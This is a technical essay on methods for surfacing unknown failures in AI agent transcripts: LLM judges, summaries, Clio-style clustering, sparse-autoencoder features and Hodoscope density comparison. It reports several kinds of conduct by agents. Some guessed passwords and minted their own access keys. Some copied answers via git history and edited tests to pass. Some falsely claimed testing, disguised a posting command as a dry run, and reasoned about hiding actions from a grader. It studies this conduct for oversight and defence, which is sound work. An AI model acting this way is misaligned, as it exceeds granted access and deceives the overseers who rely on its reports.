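Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a training review based on judges for specified behaviors. The card does not mention recursive summaries. The judge for grader awareness, Claude Opus 4.8, received a description of the behavior and the full transcript, then answered yes or no. It flagged more than half of the long coding episodes at the start of training, and the rate did not rise much afterward.

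Other judges looked for cheating and lying. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. In 0.18% of episodes on a shared set of tasks, its final report contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. An open-ended ranking cannot produce these comparisons because it has no fixed definition of cheating or lying to apply to each model.

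The judges also flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models. At 20%, a sample of 300,000 such episodes would include 60,000 with flagged attempts. If a judge rated them all as concerning, reviewers would struggle to find anything else or to pick out the few attempts that earned a reward. Anthropic noted that whether an attempt was bad often depended heavily on context.

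In the review's most instructive discovery, Anthropic noticed early in training that some computer tasks opened with a login screen but gave the model no password. Training rewarded the model for getting past the screen, so it learned to guess common passwords such as "admin123". In more extreme cases, it created new access keys for itself. Anthropic credited manual review of transcripts with finding this but did not explain how the reviewers had chosen which ones to read.

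Anthropic then built a test from other tasks that lacked passwords. Every Claude model it had released tried to guess login details every time, and Mythos 5.1 went further in around 20% of runs. The behavior had been uncommon in training because few tasks had such a login screen, not because the model usually avoided it. Its rarity would have helped a reader find it, but comparing Claude models on those tasks would not have, because they all did it.

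After this discovery, Anthropic audited every computer-use task in the training mix. About half either rewarded cheating or left an accessible way to cheat, and Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training. Reading a small number of transcripts had revealed a fault in the training process that counting known behaviors might have missed. Automated judges had struggled with these tasks because it was often unclear what should count as reward hacking.

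The November system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also covers reward hacking during training, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What a summary can lose

Summaries are worst at preserving small actions that change the meaning of the rest of the transcript. For example, an agent might take 200 actions to fix a bug, one of which is a `git log` command that reveals the answer. A reasonable summary might be that the agent inspected the repository, found the faulty function, repaired it and ran the tests, which is all true but leaves out the cheating.

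Omitting an exploit from the summary is a more serious problem than a judge's failure to recognize it. A better description of the exploit can help a judge that sees the command, but no instructions can help one that sees only "inspected the repository." The summarizing model has already filtered the transcript using the same incomplete idea of misconduct that made the search necessary. Zhong and colleagues summarize each action separately in *Hodoscope*, which keeps individual steps visible. A team could also attach an unedited list of commands, files and web addresses to each summary.

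An agent's own account can also mislead the summarizer. Agents describe their work as they go and usually finish with a report, which is easy to draw on for a summary but may be false. In one example from Anthropic's June system card, Claude claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not. A summary based on that claim would make the work look more thorough than average.

False statements can even appear inside commands. During internal use, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had instructions to take only read-only actions, but it tried to run a command that would have posted a comment on GitHub, with a message describing it as a dry run that would not post anything. A summary based on that message would have described the command incorrectly. It is safer for the summarizer to describe the tool calls and their results first, then compare them with the agent's account.

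Even a complete and accurate summary of a transcript misses any reasoning that the model didn't write down. Anthropic also examined the numbers that Claude Mythos Preview's network computes internally, using techniques that translate some of them into concepts or words. In a few training episodes, these techniques showed the model reasoning about its grader in ways that did not appear in the transcript. In one, it was considering how to disguise certain actions so that the grader would not notice them.

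The best published figures on summary quality come from the computer-use work. Anthropic staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original exchanges and rated the summaries on a four-point scale. Sumers and colleagues reported that 96% were accurate enough for judging harm and 98% were complete enough.

Those ratings are high, but finding rare failures requires very reliable summaries. If 2% of 300,000 summaries omitted something important, 6,000 would be inadequate, which is 200 times the 30 successful network bypasses expected in a sample of that size. Such omissions are unlikely to be random, since a summarizer is most likely to drop an action that looks ordinary. If they were random, they would affect few of the 30 bypasses. The comparison is only a rough guide, because the staff rated single computer-use exchanges, not long training transcripts that a model had summarized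 several times.

None of this measures the most important number, the share of real failures ranked too low for anyone to read. Anthropic's April review does not estimate it. Sumers and colleagues measured how well their harm tiers matched human judgments, including recall (the share of harmful cases that the system caught), but did not publish the results. Recall measured that way also covers only the cases that a person reviewed, so it leaves out any failure that human readers missed because of the summaries.

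## Clustering transcripts by topic and behavior

Scoring summaries only works if the judge can recognize what matters in each one. Clustering first groups similar transcripts, so a person can see what a collection contains before asking questions about it. Like the reports on computer use, it can also reveal harm that isn't visible in any single conversation.

### How Clio works

The best-documented system is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. In its first step, a small model answers fixed questions about every conversation, such as what the user is asking for, what language it is in, and how concerning it is on a scale of 1 to 5. The model describes the user's request in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other identifying details.

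A second model turns each answer into an embedding of 768 numbers, and an algorithm called k-means groups the embeddings. It places k centers, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to minimize

total cost = Σ (distance from each embedding to its cluster's center)²

The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, which can be in the thousands. Anthropic keeps the values of k it uses secret because they could reveal how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed because it didn't form a separate cluster.

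A larger model then names each cluster after reading 50 answers from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbors. The same model proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. It repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse. An analyst can start at a broad category such as academic research and narrow down to a topic such as cancer immunology.

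To protect privacy, Clio deletes clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model then removes any remaining cluster whose description reveals private information. In Anthropic's test, about 10% of raw conversations contained private information, but no final cluster description did. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) later showed on a local copy of Clio that a determined attacker could still extract private medical details.

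Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $49. At the same prices, reading 100,000 agent transcripts of 200,000 tokens each would cost about $5,000.

### Accuracy and early discoveries

To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 known categories. Clio put 94% of them in the right category. In a similar test on harmful topics, it got 84% right. Staff checked 5,904 real assignments by hand and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

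Those figures apply only to topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for clusters that describe Claude's behavior, which the tests did not cover. Artificial data may also be easier to cluster than real data. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared automatic groupings of errors in generated text with human groupings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. K-means scored 0.44 on synthetic errors but only 0.05 on real ones. Language models that grouped the real errors directly scored 0.17 or less. A low score does not make the clusters useless, since there may be several sensible ways to group errors, but it is a reason to doubt that Clio would also score 94% on failures.

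Clio revealed real misuse. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complex prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts that were reselling access to Claude. For safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the size thresholds and lets a few authorized staff trace results to accounts.

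Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to find mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers. For each cluster, they compared the average concern rating with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. In clusters where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

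All these discoveries concern what users did or how classifiers responded. They are good evidence that clustering can expose coordinated abuse, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find unexpected model behavior.

### What Anthropic and others built next

Anthropic soon used Clio for research on the economy. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), the first study took around a million conversations from a seven-day period and kept those about work. In 2026 Anthropic let outside researchers design studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes projects by groups at Stanford and Oxford and by the evaluator METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations it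 studied.

The outside researchers could not read the conversations, so they had no easy way to catch errors caused by a badly worded question. They first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters.

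*Urania* (2025) replaced Clio's informal privacy protections with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the output. This limit is valuable for publishing usage statistics, but it makes the method unsuitable for finding a single strange conversation.

### Choosing what to embed

The most important design choice is what text to embed. Transcripts usually differ more in subject than in conduct, and k-means splits along the largest differences. Suppose an agent works on two subjects and cheats in half the transcripts on each. In the embedding space, the subjects are 4 units apart, and honest work and cheating are 1 unit apart. With two clusters, splitting by subject leaves every transcript 0.5 units from its center, a squared distance of 0.25. Splitting by conduct leaves every transcript 2 units away, a squared distance of 4. K-means minimizes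 the total squared distance, so it will split by subject, and each cluster will mix honest work with cheating.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) clustered 1,000 solutions to school math problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by whether they were about time, money or counting objects. An embedding model instructed to focus on reasoning style produced much the same groups. In a related search test, the query "model stuck in repetitive loop" was meant to find text that repeated itself, but ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops.

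One remedy is to embed a description of the agent's conduct. The answer to "What did the agent do that the user had not asked for?" might be "guessed a password" both for a transcript about a shop's website and for one about a hospital's database, so their embeddings would be close together. The question also needs to allow the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic warns in its guidance that if Claude has to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor, and the clusters will exaggerate how often problems occur.

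Many recent systems still cluster by subject. *TraceDance* (2026) builds tests of agents' behavior from real sessions. It used a model to write one phrase for the domain and another for the task type of each of 20,000 coding-agent and assistant sessions, then grouped the domain phrases into 20 clusters and the task-type phrases into another 20. The clusters show what work the sessions contained, but the 87 behavior tests in the paper's main results came from a catalog written in advance.

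*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) clusters single steps instead of whole runs, and does this for millions of steps without asking a language model to read each one. Dar reports that long steps cluster badly because they can contain blocks of code unrelated to the behavior of interest. When a behavior always leaves the same words, such as an error message, text patterns can sort steps with less computation. Taxi can also use a small decision model to match steps to written definitions, although Dar has not yet tested that feature across the whole system.

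Even a good description of an agent's behavior partly reflects the task and the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed 345,667 transcripts from 21 benchmarks and, after controlling for both, found stable patterns that came from the underlying model. Without such controls, a cluster that looks like a model's trait may only reflect the tools it had. The study also discarded runs with fewer than five steps because they contained too little behavior to annotate. That is reasonable for studying traits, but someone looking for failures would want to keep runs in which the agent gave up immediately.

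### Clustering on sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to separate conduct from subject. It is a small network that translates the numbers inside a language model, called activations, into a longer list of features:

features = σ(W₁ × activations + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

Here σ sets weak signals to zero, and the weights W and offsets b are learned in training. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes having many active features, so only a few are active on any token. Each feature tends to match one concept, such as mentions of dogs or text that keeps repeating. The model supplying the activations only reads the transcripts, so it doesn't have to be the one that wrote them.

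Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with 65,536 features, and recorded each feature's strongest activation anywhere in a text. A language model labeled each feature by comparing phrases that activated it with phrases that did not. To cluster the math solutions by reasoning style, the researchers kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". The solutions now fell into groups by style, such as those using "First" and "Then" and those using "so" and "since".

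The boundaries between these groups were unclear. A judge given only the cluster descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right group, compared with 42% to 98% for the ordinary clusters.

Features can also reveal strange combinations in a collection that has no comparison group. Jiang and colleagues scored each pair of features i and j by how much more often they appeared together than chance would predict:

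NPMI = ln[p(i,j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −ln p(i,j)

This score, called normalized pointwise mutual information, is 0 when two features are independent and 1 when they only ever appear together. If two features each occur in 10 of 1,000 texts and appear together in 5, the score is 0.74. The researchers then dropped pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". In a test with 10 planted texts among 990 others, the method recovered the planted combinations. A language model that read the whole collection found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

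The same method showed that math prompts in the training data for the model Tulu 3 were often paired with answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". Further tests showed that Tulu had learned the phrase and also used it on some coding questions. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Tulu's developers gave the model generating the data, but the search found its effect without anyone specifying what to look for. The method is promising for cases like `git log`, where each action is ordinary and only the combination is suspicious. But two features that each occur only once, in the same text, also get a perfect score of 1, so the list needs a minimum count, and that minimum excludes one-off events.

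The reader also limits what the method can find. Jiang and colleagues could process only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens. About 4,000 features had no label, possibly because the provider had removed many harmful ones. That would be a serious gap for anyone looking for misconduct.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied features to longer transcripts by cutting them into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens. They trained a model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and collected 6,400 transcripts from two training runs. They ranked features by how strongly their activity changed during training, then had a language model group related features into hypotheses. One hypothesis was that the agent increasingly talked like Napoleon. They also generated hypotheses from recursive summaries.

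To test the hypotheses, they asked a judge which of two 250-token excerpts came later in training, with and without the hypothesis as a hint. They counted 26 of 29 hypotheses based on grouped features as significant, compared with 9 of 20 based on single features and 3 of 14 based on summaries. The last two counts are questionable because the examples listed for them have p-values from 0.07 to 0.75, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The short excerpts also put summaries at a disadvantage, since summaries tend to describe strategies that unfold over a whole game.

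People benefited less reliably. In a study with 32 volunteers, accuracy rose for 7 of 12 grouped-feature hypotheses and 1 of 6 summary hypotheses. One hypothesis, about diplomacy in foreign languages, lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points. Yet three experts had rated the summary hypotheses as the most helpful, so a convincing description of a behavior may still be inaccurate or unhelpful.

The most relevant discovery began with a feature for duplicate messages. The game rewarded each message, so the agent had learned to send the same one repeatedly. While reading the transcripts this feature led them to, the researchers noticed that the agent had also, unexpectedly, started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A simple text search confirmed both trends.

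### Turning a map into a reading list

A cluster map shows what is present without saying what to read first. Clio's interface can color clusters by size, growth or classifier score, and each choice would send a reader somewhere different. An invented example shows how:

| Cluster | Transcripts | Growth since last month | Distance to nearest cluster | Average concern (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
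| Fix failing tests | 12,000 | 1.0× | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Generate search keywords | 3,000 | 10× | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Inspect project history | 2,250 | 1.1× | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Guess login details | 400 | 1.0× | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| Write Latin poetry | 60 | 1.0× | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Sorting by size puts either routine bug fixing or Latin poetry first, depending on the direction. Sorting by distance also puts the unusual but harmless poetry first. Sorting by growth puts the possible spam campaign first, and sorting by the judge column puts the password guessing first. If 250 of the history inspections are agents copying the answer, as in the earlier four-behavior example, none of the columns shows it.

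Growth and the judge's rating are the most useful of these because each can catch what the other misses, as can the frequency ratio and a judge's rating of single transcripts. An average rating can still hide a rare but severe failure. If one transcript in a cluster of 500 is rated 5 and the rest are rated 1, the average is 1.008. Sorting clusters by their highest rating avoids this but produces more false alarms.

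Measuring growth also requires stable clusters. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groupings, so a cluster can seem to grow when only its boundary has moved. Taxi keeps the old clusters and can assign each new step to the nearest one, which makes the counts comparable. But a new kind of behavior then gets assigned to an old cluster, and Dar acknowledges that outdated categories can distort the view of new data.

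Clustering individual steps allows another kind of ranking. Dar points out that it turns each run into a sequence of labels, which anomaly-detection software can analyze. For example, if only one in 200 history inspections is immediately followed by a finished repair, that transition has a surprisal of 7.6 bits, even if both steps are common.

### What clusters hide

A single rare event almost never forms its own cluster. K-means minimizes the total squared distance between embeddings and their cluster centers. Developers often scale embeddings to length 1, so no embedding can be more than 2 units from a center, and giving one strange transcript its own cluster in a large collection lowers the total by about 4 at most. Splitting 1,000 ordinary transcripts more finely lowers it by 50 if each one's squared distance falls by 0.05. K-means will therefore usually use an extra cluster for the ordinary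 transcripts and leave the strange one in the nearest group. Other algorithms, such as HDBSCAN, can leave outliers unassigned, but someone still has to look through them.

Size thresholds remove small groups even when the clustering is perfect. Annamalai and colleagues give a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. That threshold would remove all the roughly 30 successful network bypasses expected in 300,000 of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Developers searching their own training transcripts usually have no users whose privacy needs protecting, so they can drop the threshold.

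Cluster names can introduce further errors. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) explains that a model that labels one cluster at a time can give two clusters the same name, or names too vague to identify them. Clio's contrasting examples reduce this problem. Using more clusters can separate mixed groups, but *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering* (2025) found that names became harder to interpret as the number of clusters grew in social media data.

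Cluster names can also make behavior sound worse than it is. Clio's instructions slightly favor names that clearly describe harm, and Anthropic found that Clio could label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends using clusters to understand what kinds of problems occur, and using separate classifiers to count them.

The opposite error is more dangerous in a search for unknown failures, because people have no reason to open a cluster with a harmless name. In the invented example, "Inspect project history" accurately describes all 2,250 transcripts, including the 250 in which the agent copied the answer. A random sample of 10 would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of those 250, and a sample of 20 would have about a 91% chance. Reading a few random transcripts from every large cluster, including the dull ones, is therefore worth the time.

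## Comparing the behavior of two groups of transcripts

A cluster with a dull name is worth reading if one model accounts for far more of it than the others. A frequency ratio can show this, but only after someone has sorted the actions into categories. Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, works without categories by mapping the actions from several groups of transcripts and showing where one group is much denser than the rest.

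The method assumes that misbehavior varies between models and between benchmarks. A model that has learned to cheat will do things that a weaker model doesn't, and a model will behave differently on a benchmark with a loophole than on one without. METR, for example, found that OpenAI's o3 and later powerful models hacked their rewards in more sophisticated ways than earlier models had. Comparing groups lets a reader skip what all the agents do, such as opening files and running tests.

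### From actions to a map

Hodoscope first has a language model summarize every action in two lines of about ten words each. The first line describes what the agent did, and the second describes why it seems to have done it. If an agent prints 21 lines of a file from Django, a web framework, a good summary is "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The model must leave out the names of libraries, files and functions, because those names would group actions by project instead of by purpose. It must also mention any failure, so that a failed attempt to move a file does not look like a successful one.

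Zhong and colleagues refined these instructions on 19 ordinary actions, none of which involved cheating. They checked that actions with the same purpose in different projects had similar embeddings.

Hodoscope then embeds each summary in 3,072 dimensions and uses an algorithm called t-SNE to place the summaries on a two-dimensional map, keeping close neighbors close where it can. People can look at a two-dimensional map, and estimating density is far more practical on it than in the original space. However, the map distorts the data, and long distances on it mean little. Before running t-SNE, Hodoscope copies actions from the smaller groups, with slight random changes, until all the groups are the same size, so that a large group doesn't dominate the layout. It discards the copies before measuring density.

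Most of the cost comes from the summaries. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35. At that price, 300,000 transcripts with 200 actions each would cost about $177,000, so a developer with a very large collection would have to sample it or use cheaper models.

### Subtracting densities

To measure density, Hodoscope places a small bell-shaped hill on each of a group's actions and averages the hills. This is kernel density estimation. A standard formula, Scott's rule, sets the width of the hills:

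width = 1.06 × spread of the points × n^(−1/5)

The width is 27% of the spread for a group of 940 actions and 14% for a group of 26,375. Smaller groups therefore get blurrier maps, in which a small cluster can merge with its surroundings.

The central formula compares group g with the average of the others at each point p on the map:

difference_g(p) = density_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × (sum of the other groups' densities at p)

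K is the number of groups. Suppose there are three, with densities at some point of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01. For the group with the highest density, the difference is

0.30 − (0.05 + 0.01)/2 = 0.27

The map shows positive differences in red and negative ones in blue. A reader picks a group, looks for red areas, and clicks on a few points to see the original actions. The colors show where to look, but they are not a statistical test.

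Some teams will want a list instead, and Hodoscope can produce one by choosing actions one at a time. It takes the action with the highest weight first, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already chosen

The weight is the density difference rescaled to run from 0.1 to 1 where the difference is positive and from 0 to 0.1 where it is negative. An action with a weight of 0.9 at a distance of 0.5 scores 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5), so it is chosen before one with a weight of 0.3 at a distance of 1.2, which scores 0.36. If the next action in the first area also has a weight of 0.9 but is only 0.3 from a chosen one, it scores 0.27, and the action from the second area is chosen next. The list therefore draws from different areas of the map instead of showing the same exploit repeatedly. In the tool's documentation, Zhong and colleagues recommend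 the map over the list for people exploring the data themselves.

### The discovery in Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark that removes most of the code from a software library and asks an agent to rewrite it. OpenHands, which makes open-source coding agents, had published transcripts of models attempting it. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 of these models and saw that a cluster of commands for browsing project history was unusually dense for MiniMax-M2.5. They read a few of these actions and found the agent looking up the version that still contained the original code and copying it.

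The benchmark had supplied each project with its full history. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, describes the fix, which was to give agents only the latest version. OpenHands then ran the models again and reported these results for five of them:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Run time before | Run time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
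| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5. Its transcripts show the copying, its score fell by more than half once copying was impossible, and its runs took nearly four times as long. The other four models' lower scores are harder to interpret. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark had 16 tasks and that each of these four models solved two fewer after the fix. An agent can easily solve two more or two fewer tasks on a second attempt. DeepSeek's runs also became faster after the fix, although losing a shortcut would normally make them slower.

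This flaw counts as a previously unknown failure because nobody had reported it in Commit0, but it was not a new kind of failure. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the same leak had appeared first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. By the time the Commit0 flaw was found, people who followed coding benchmarks had good reason to be suspicious of `git log`, and searching every benchmark's transcripts for that command would probably also have exposed the flaw.

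*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin) describes how a much cruder comparison exposed the same leak at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. A model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend of training, while other benchmarks showed no such gain. Poolside found the history exploit and then the same flaw in several related benchmarks. A sudden jump in one score is easy to notice, but it appears only when cheating succeeds often enough to raise the average.

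### Two exploits that were already public

Zhong and colleagues also tried Hodoscope on failures that others had already documented. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so any agent that passes has cheated. The researchers compared about 26,000 of GPT-5's actions on these tasks with about 7,000 on the original, solvable versions. The map showed separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases to the code, and storing hidden state to satisfy a particular test. Opening 12 actions was enough to identify all three strategies.

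The other trial used the iQuest-Coder-V1 transcripts from the `git log` example. Only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions used `git log`, but they formed a cluster that was easy to see next to the actions of four other models. Each of the three investigations took less than ten minutes of reading.

Zhong and colleagues describe the rediscoveries as blind, which is hard to accept for ImpossibleBench because Zhong and Raghunathan co-wrote the paper introducing it and knew how agents cheated on it. The researchers were also the only reviewers, so the ten-minute figure may not hold for someone less familiar with reward hacking.

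### How soon the first case appears

To measure how much reading their system saved, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules for identifying the known exploits, such as any edit to a test file on ImpossibleBench. They then recorded how far down each list the first matching action came, averaging over ten runs that each used a random half of the data. They also removed parts of the system one at a time.

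| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope with weaker models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Density without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Comparison without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Distance only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Each time, Hodoscope put a confirmed case among the first four actions on average, 6 to 23 times sooner than random order. This saves more reading when the exploit is rare. If a share *p* of actions is bad, someone reading in random order needs about 1/*p* actions to find the first one. History exploits made up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions, so a reader would have found one by about the sixth action in random order. On ImpossibleBench the share was 1.1%, so it would have taken about 91 actions. At 30 seconds per action, Hodoscope would cut that reading from about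 45 minutes to two.

Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where embedding the raw text instead of summaries moved the first case from 3rd to 31st in the ranking. Cheaper models did nearly as well as the default ones, although they were older than the agents whose actions they summarized. This is encouraging for monitoring models more capable than the available summarizers. The summarizer only has to describe each action, and a person decides whether the action is wrong.

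Choosing transcripts evenly from across the map, without considering density, did worse on average than choosing them at random in all three tests. It leads the reader to isolated oddities, which are mostly harmless.

HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that can leave outliers unassigned, failed for a related reason. Zhong and colleagues ran it on the comparison groups and ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fit the resulting clusters. They used the answers, which would not be available in a real search, to choose the best minimum cluster size for each test (128, 256 and 2), but HDBSCAN still did worse than Hodoscope every time. An action can fit poorly because it is part of a repeated exploit or because it is a one-off, and HDBSCAN does not distinguish between them. Hodoscope ranks the repeated exploit higher because it looks for places where the target group is dense and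 the others are sparse.

### How much the comparison adds

The third row of the table shows that comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where it moved the first case from 62nd to 4th. Even there, the result without comparison varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 72. Looking at the densest parts of MiniMax-M2.5's own map found a case just as quickly on Commit0 and took one more action on SWE-bench. This is probably because the common exploits formed dense patches of their own, while the rarer test edits stood out only when compared with honest work.

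Comparison did help in another way on Commit0. The first 20 actions on Hodoscope's list included 5.6 confirmed cases on average, compared with 3.7 using density alone and 3.3 in random order. On the other two benchmarks, Hodoscope's first 20 included only 1.2 and 1.3. The list deliberately draws actions from different parts of the map, so a reader may see an exploit only once, among about 19 ordinary actions, and has to recognize it on sight. The experiment did not test whether people can do this, because fixed rules identified the exploits. A person could easily miss a single `git log`, as the judge did.

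The measurement also depended on the reader already knowing which group to examine. Zhong and colleagues chose MiniMax-M2.5 because it was the best-performing open-weight model at the time. Its 163 history exploits are less than 1% of the 18,503 actions in the Commit0 collection, so a reader sampling at random from the whole collection might need as many as 113 actions to find one, though the number would be lower if other models were cheating too. A reader using Hodoscope could take the top action from each of the 15 models in turn and would reach MiniMax-M2.5's by the 15th. The six-to-one advantage on Commit0 may therefore understate how much the tool helps a reader who does not know which model to suspect.

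### When groups differ too little or too much

If every group misbehaves equally often, the difference in density is zero and comparing the groups won't reveal the misbehavior. Adding more comparison groups helps somewhat. If the target had a density of 0.30 for an exploit, and 4 of 14 other models used it as much while the other 10 never did, the difference would still be 0.21. But reward hacking may be too widespread for extra groups to solve the problem. *AgentCompass* (2026) examined successful attempts at two coding benchmarks and found suspected reward hacking, such as changing tests or retrieving the correct repair, in most of the models. It counted any action that looked like hacking, whether or not the action had led to the success, so its figures are probably too high.

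Models can still differ greatly in how often they cheat. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor tested models on SWE-Bench Pro before and after removing the project history and restricting internet access. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than 1 point, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell by 14.1 points at its highest effort setting and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell by 20.7. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.6 would probably have exposed the cheating, but comparing it with Composer 2.5 might have hidden much of it.

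However, Opus 4.6 would not be a safe baseline for every benchmark, because a model's honesty on one is poor evidence of its honesty on another. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR finding that Opus 4.6 tried to hack its reward in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark.

Very rare behavior is harder to find. A single action in a group of 26,375 contributes 1/26,375 of the group's density, which is too little to color the map. At 200 actions per transcript, the 30 or so successful network bypasses expected in Anthropic's training sample would be 30 points among 60 million. An isolated action can still reach the list if it is far from everything else, since a weight of 0.1 at a distance of 3 gives a fairly high score of 0.3. But it would be ranked against every other oddity on the map.

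Most differences between models are unrelated to misbehavior. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared ten coding agents and found that a simple classifier could use the agents' habits to identify which one had produced a new transcript, with 85.7% accuracy. A map comparing those agents would have many red areas that reflect only harmless differences, such as a preferred way of debugging.

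Zhong and colleagues acknowledge all these limits. They reply that newer models often do behave differently from established ones, and that density alone still beats random order when no comparison group is available. They accept that finding a failure in only a few transcripts would probably take further assumptions or a targeted check. They consider it the reader's job to sort out harmless differences, which is fair, but it makes the reader's time the main limit. They did not measure how much time readers would spend on harmless clusters in a collection with no exploit to find.

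### Comparing answers to the same prompts

In model diffing, a related approach, researchers give two models the same prompts and look for consistent differences between their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had a language model list the differences between the two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. They clustered the lists and turned each cluster into a claim such as "model A gives harmful advice more often". They compared this method with the sparse-autoencoder method of Jiang and colleagues and checked the claims on 500 new prompts.

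Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice was giving harmful answers. This difference appeared in only 3.4% of the test pairs but identified the right model every time, so matched prompts can reveal fairly rare behavior. The methods also found changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented, all of them stylistic. For example, the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

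Neither method found that another modified model had been trained to assume the user was a woman. The prompts rarely gave the model a reason to show this assumption, and its answers never stated it. Both methods instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Comparing groups can only reveal behavior that the transcripts contain, and people can mistake a side effect for the whole explanation of how the groups differ.

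### Giving the discoveries to judges

Once a person has confirmed a new failure, they can add examples of it to a judge's instructions. Zhong and colleagues tested this on ImpossibleBench with six examples they picked from the map in under ten minutes, each with a comment on why it was cheating. The original instructions already told the judge to look for cheating and said changing tests was never acceptable.

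The table gives two measures of accuracy. One is the chance that the judge rates a cheating transcript as more suspicious than an honest one (guessing would give 50%). The other is the share of cheating transcripts the judge catches at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Judge | Ranks cheating higher, before → after | Caught at 5% false positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% → 68.4% | 0% → 0% |
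| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% → 71.2% | 36.3% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.5% → 90.7% | 70.6% → 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.7% → 92.6% | 86.0% → 58.0% |

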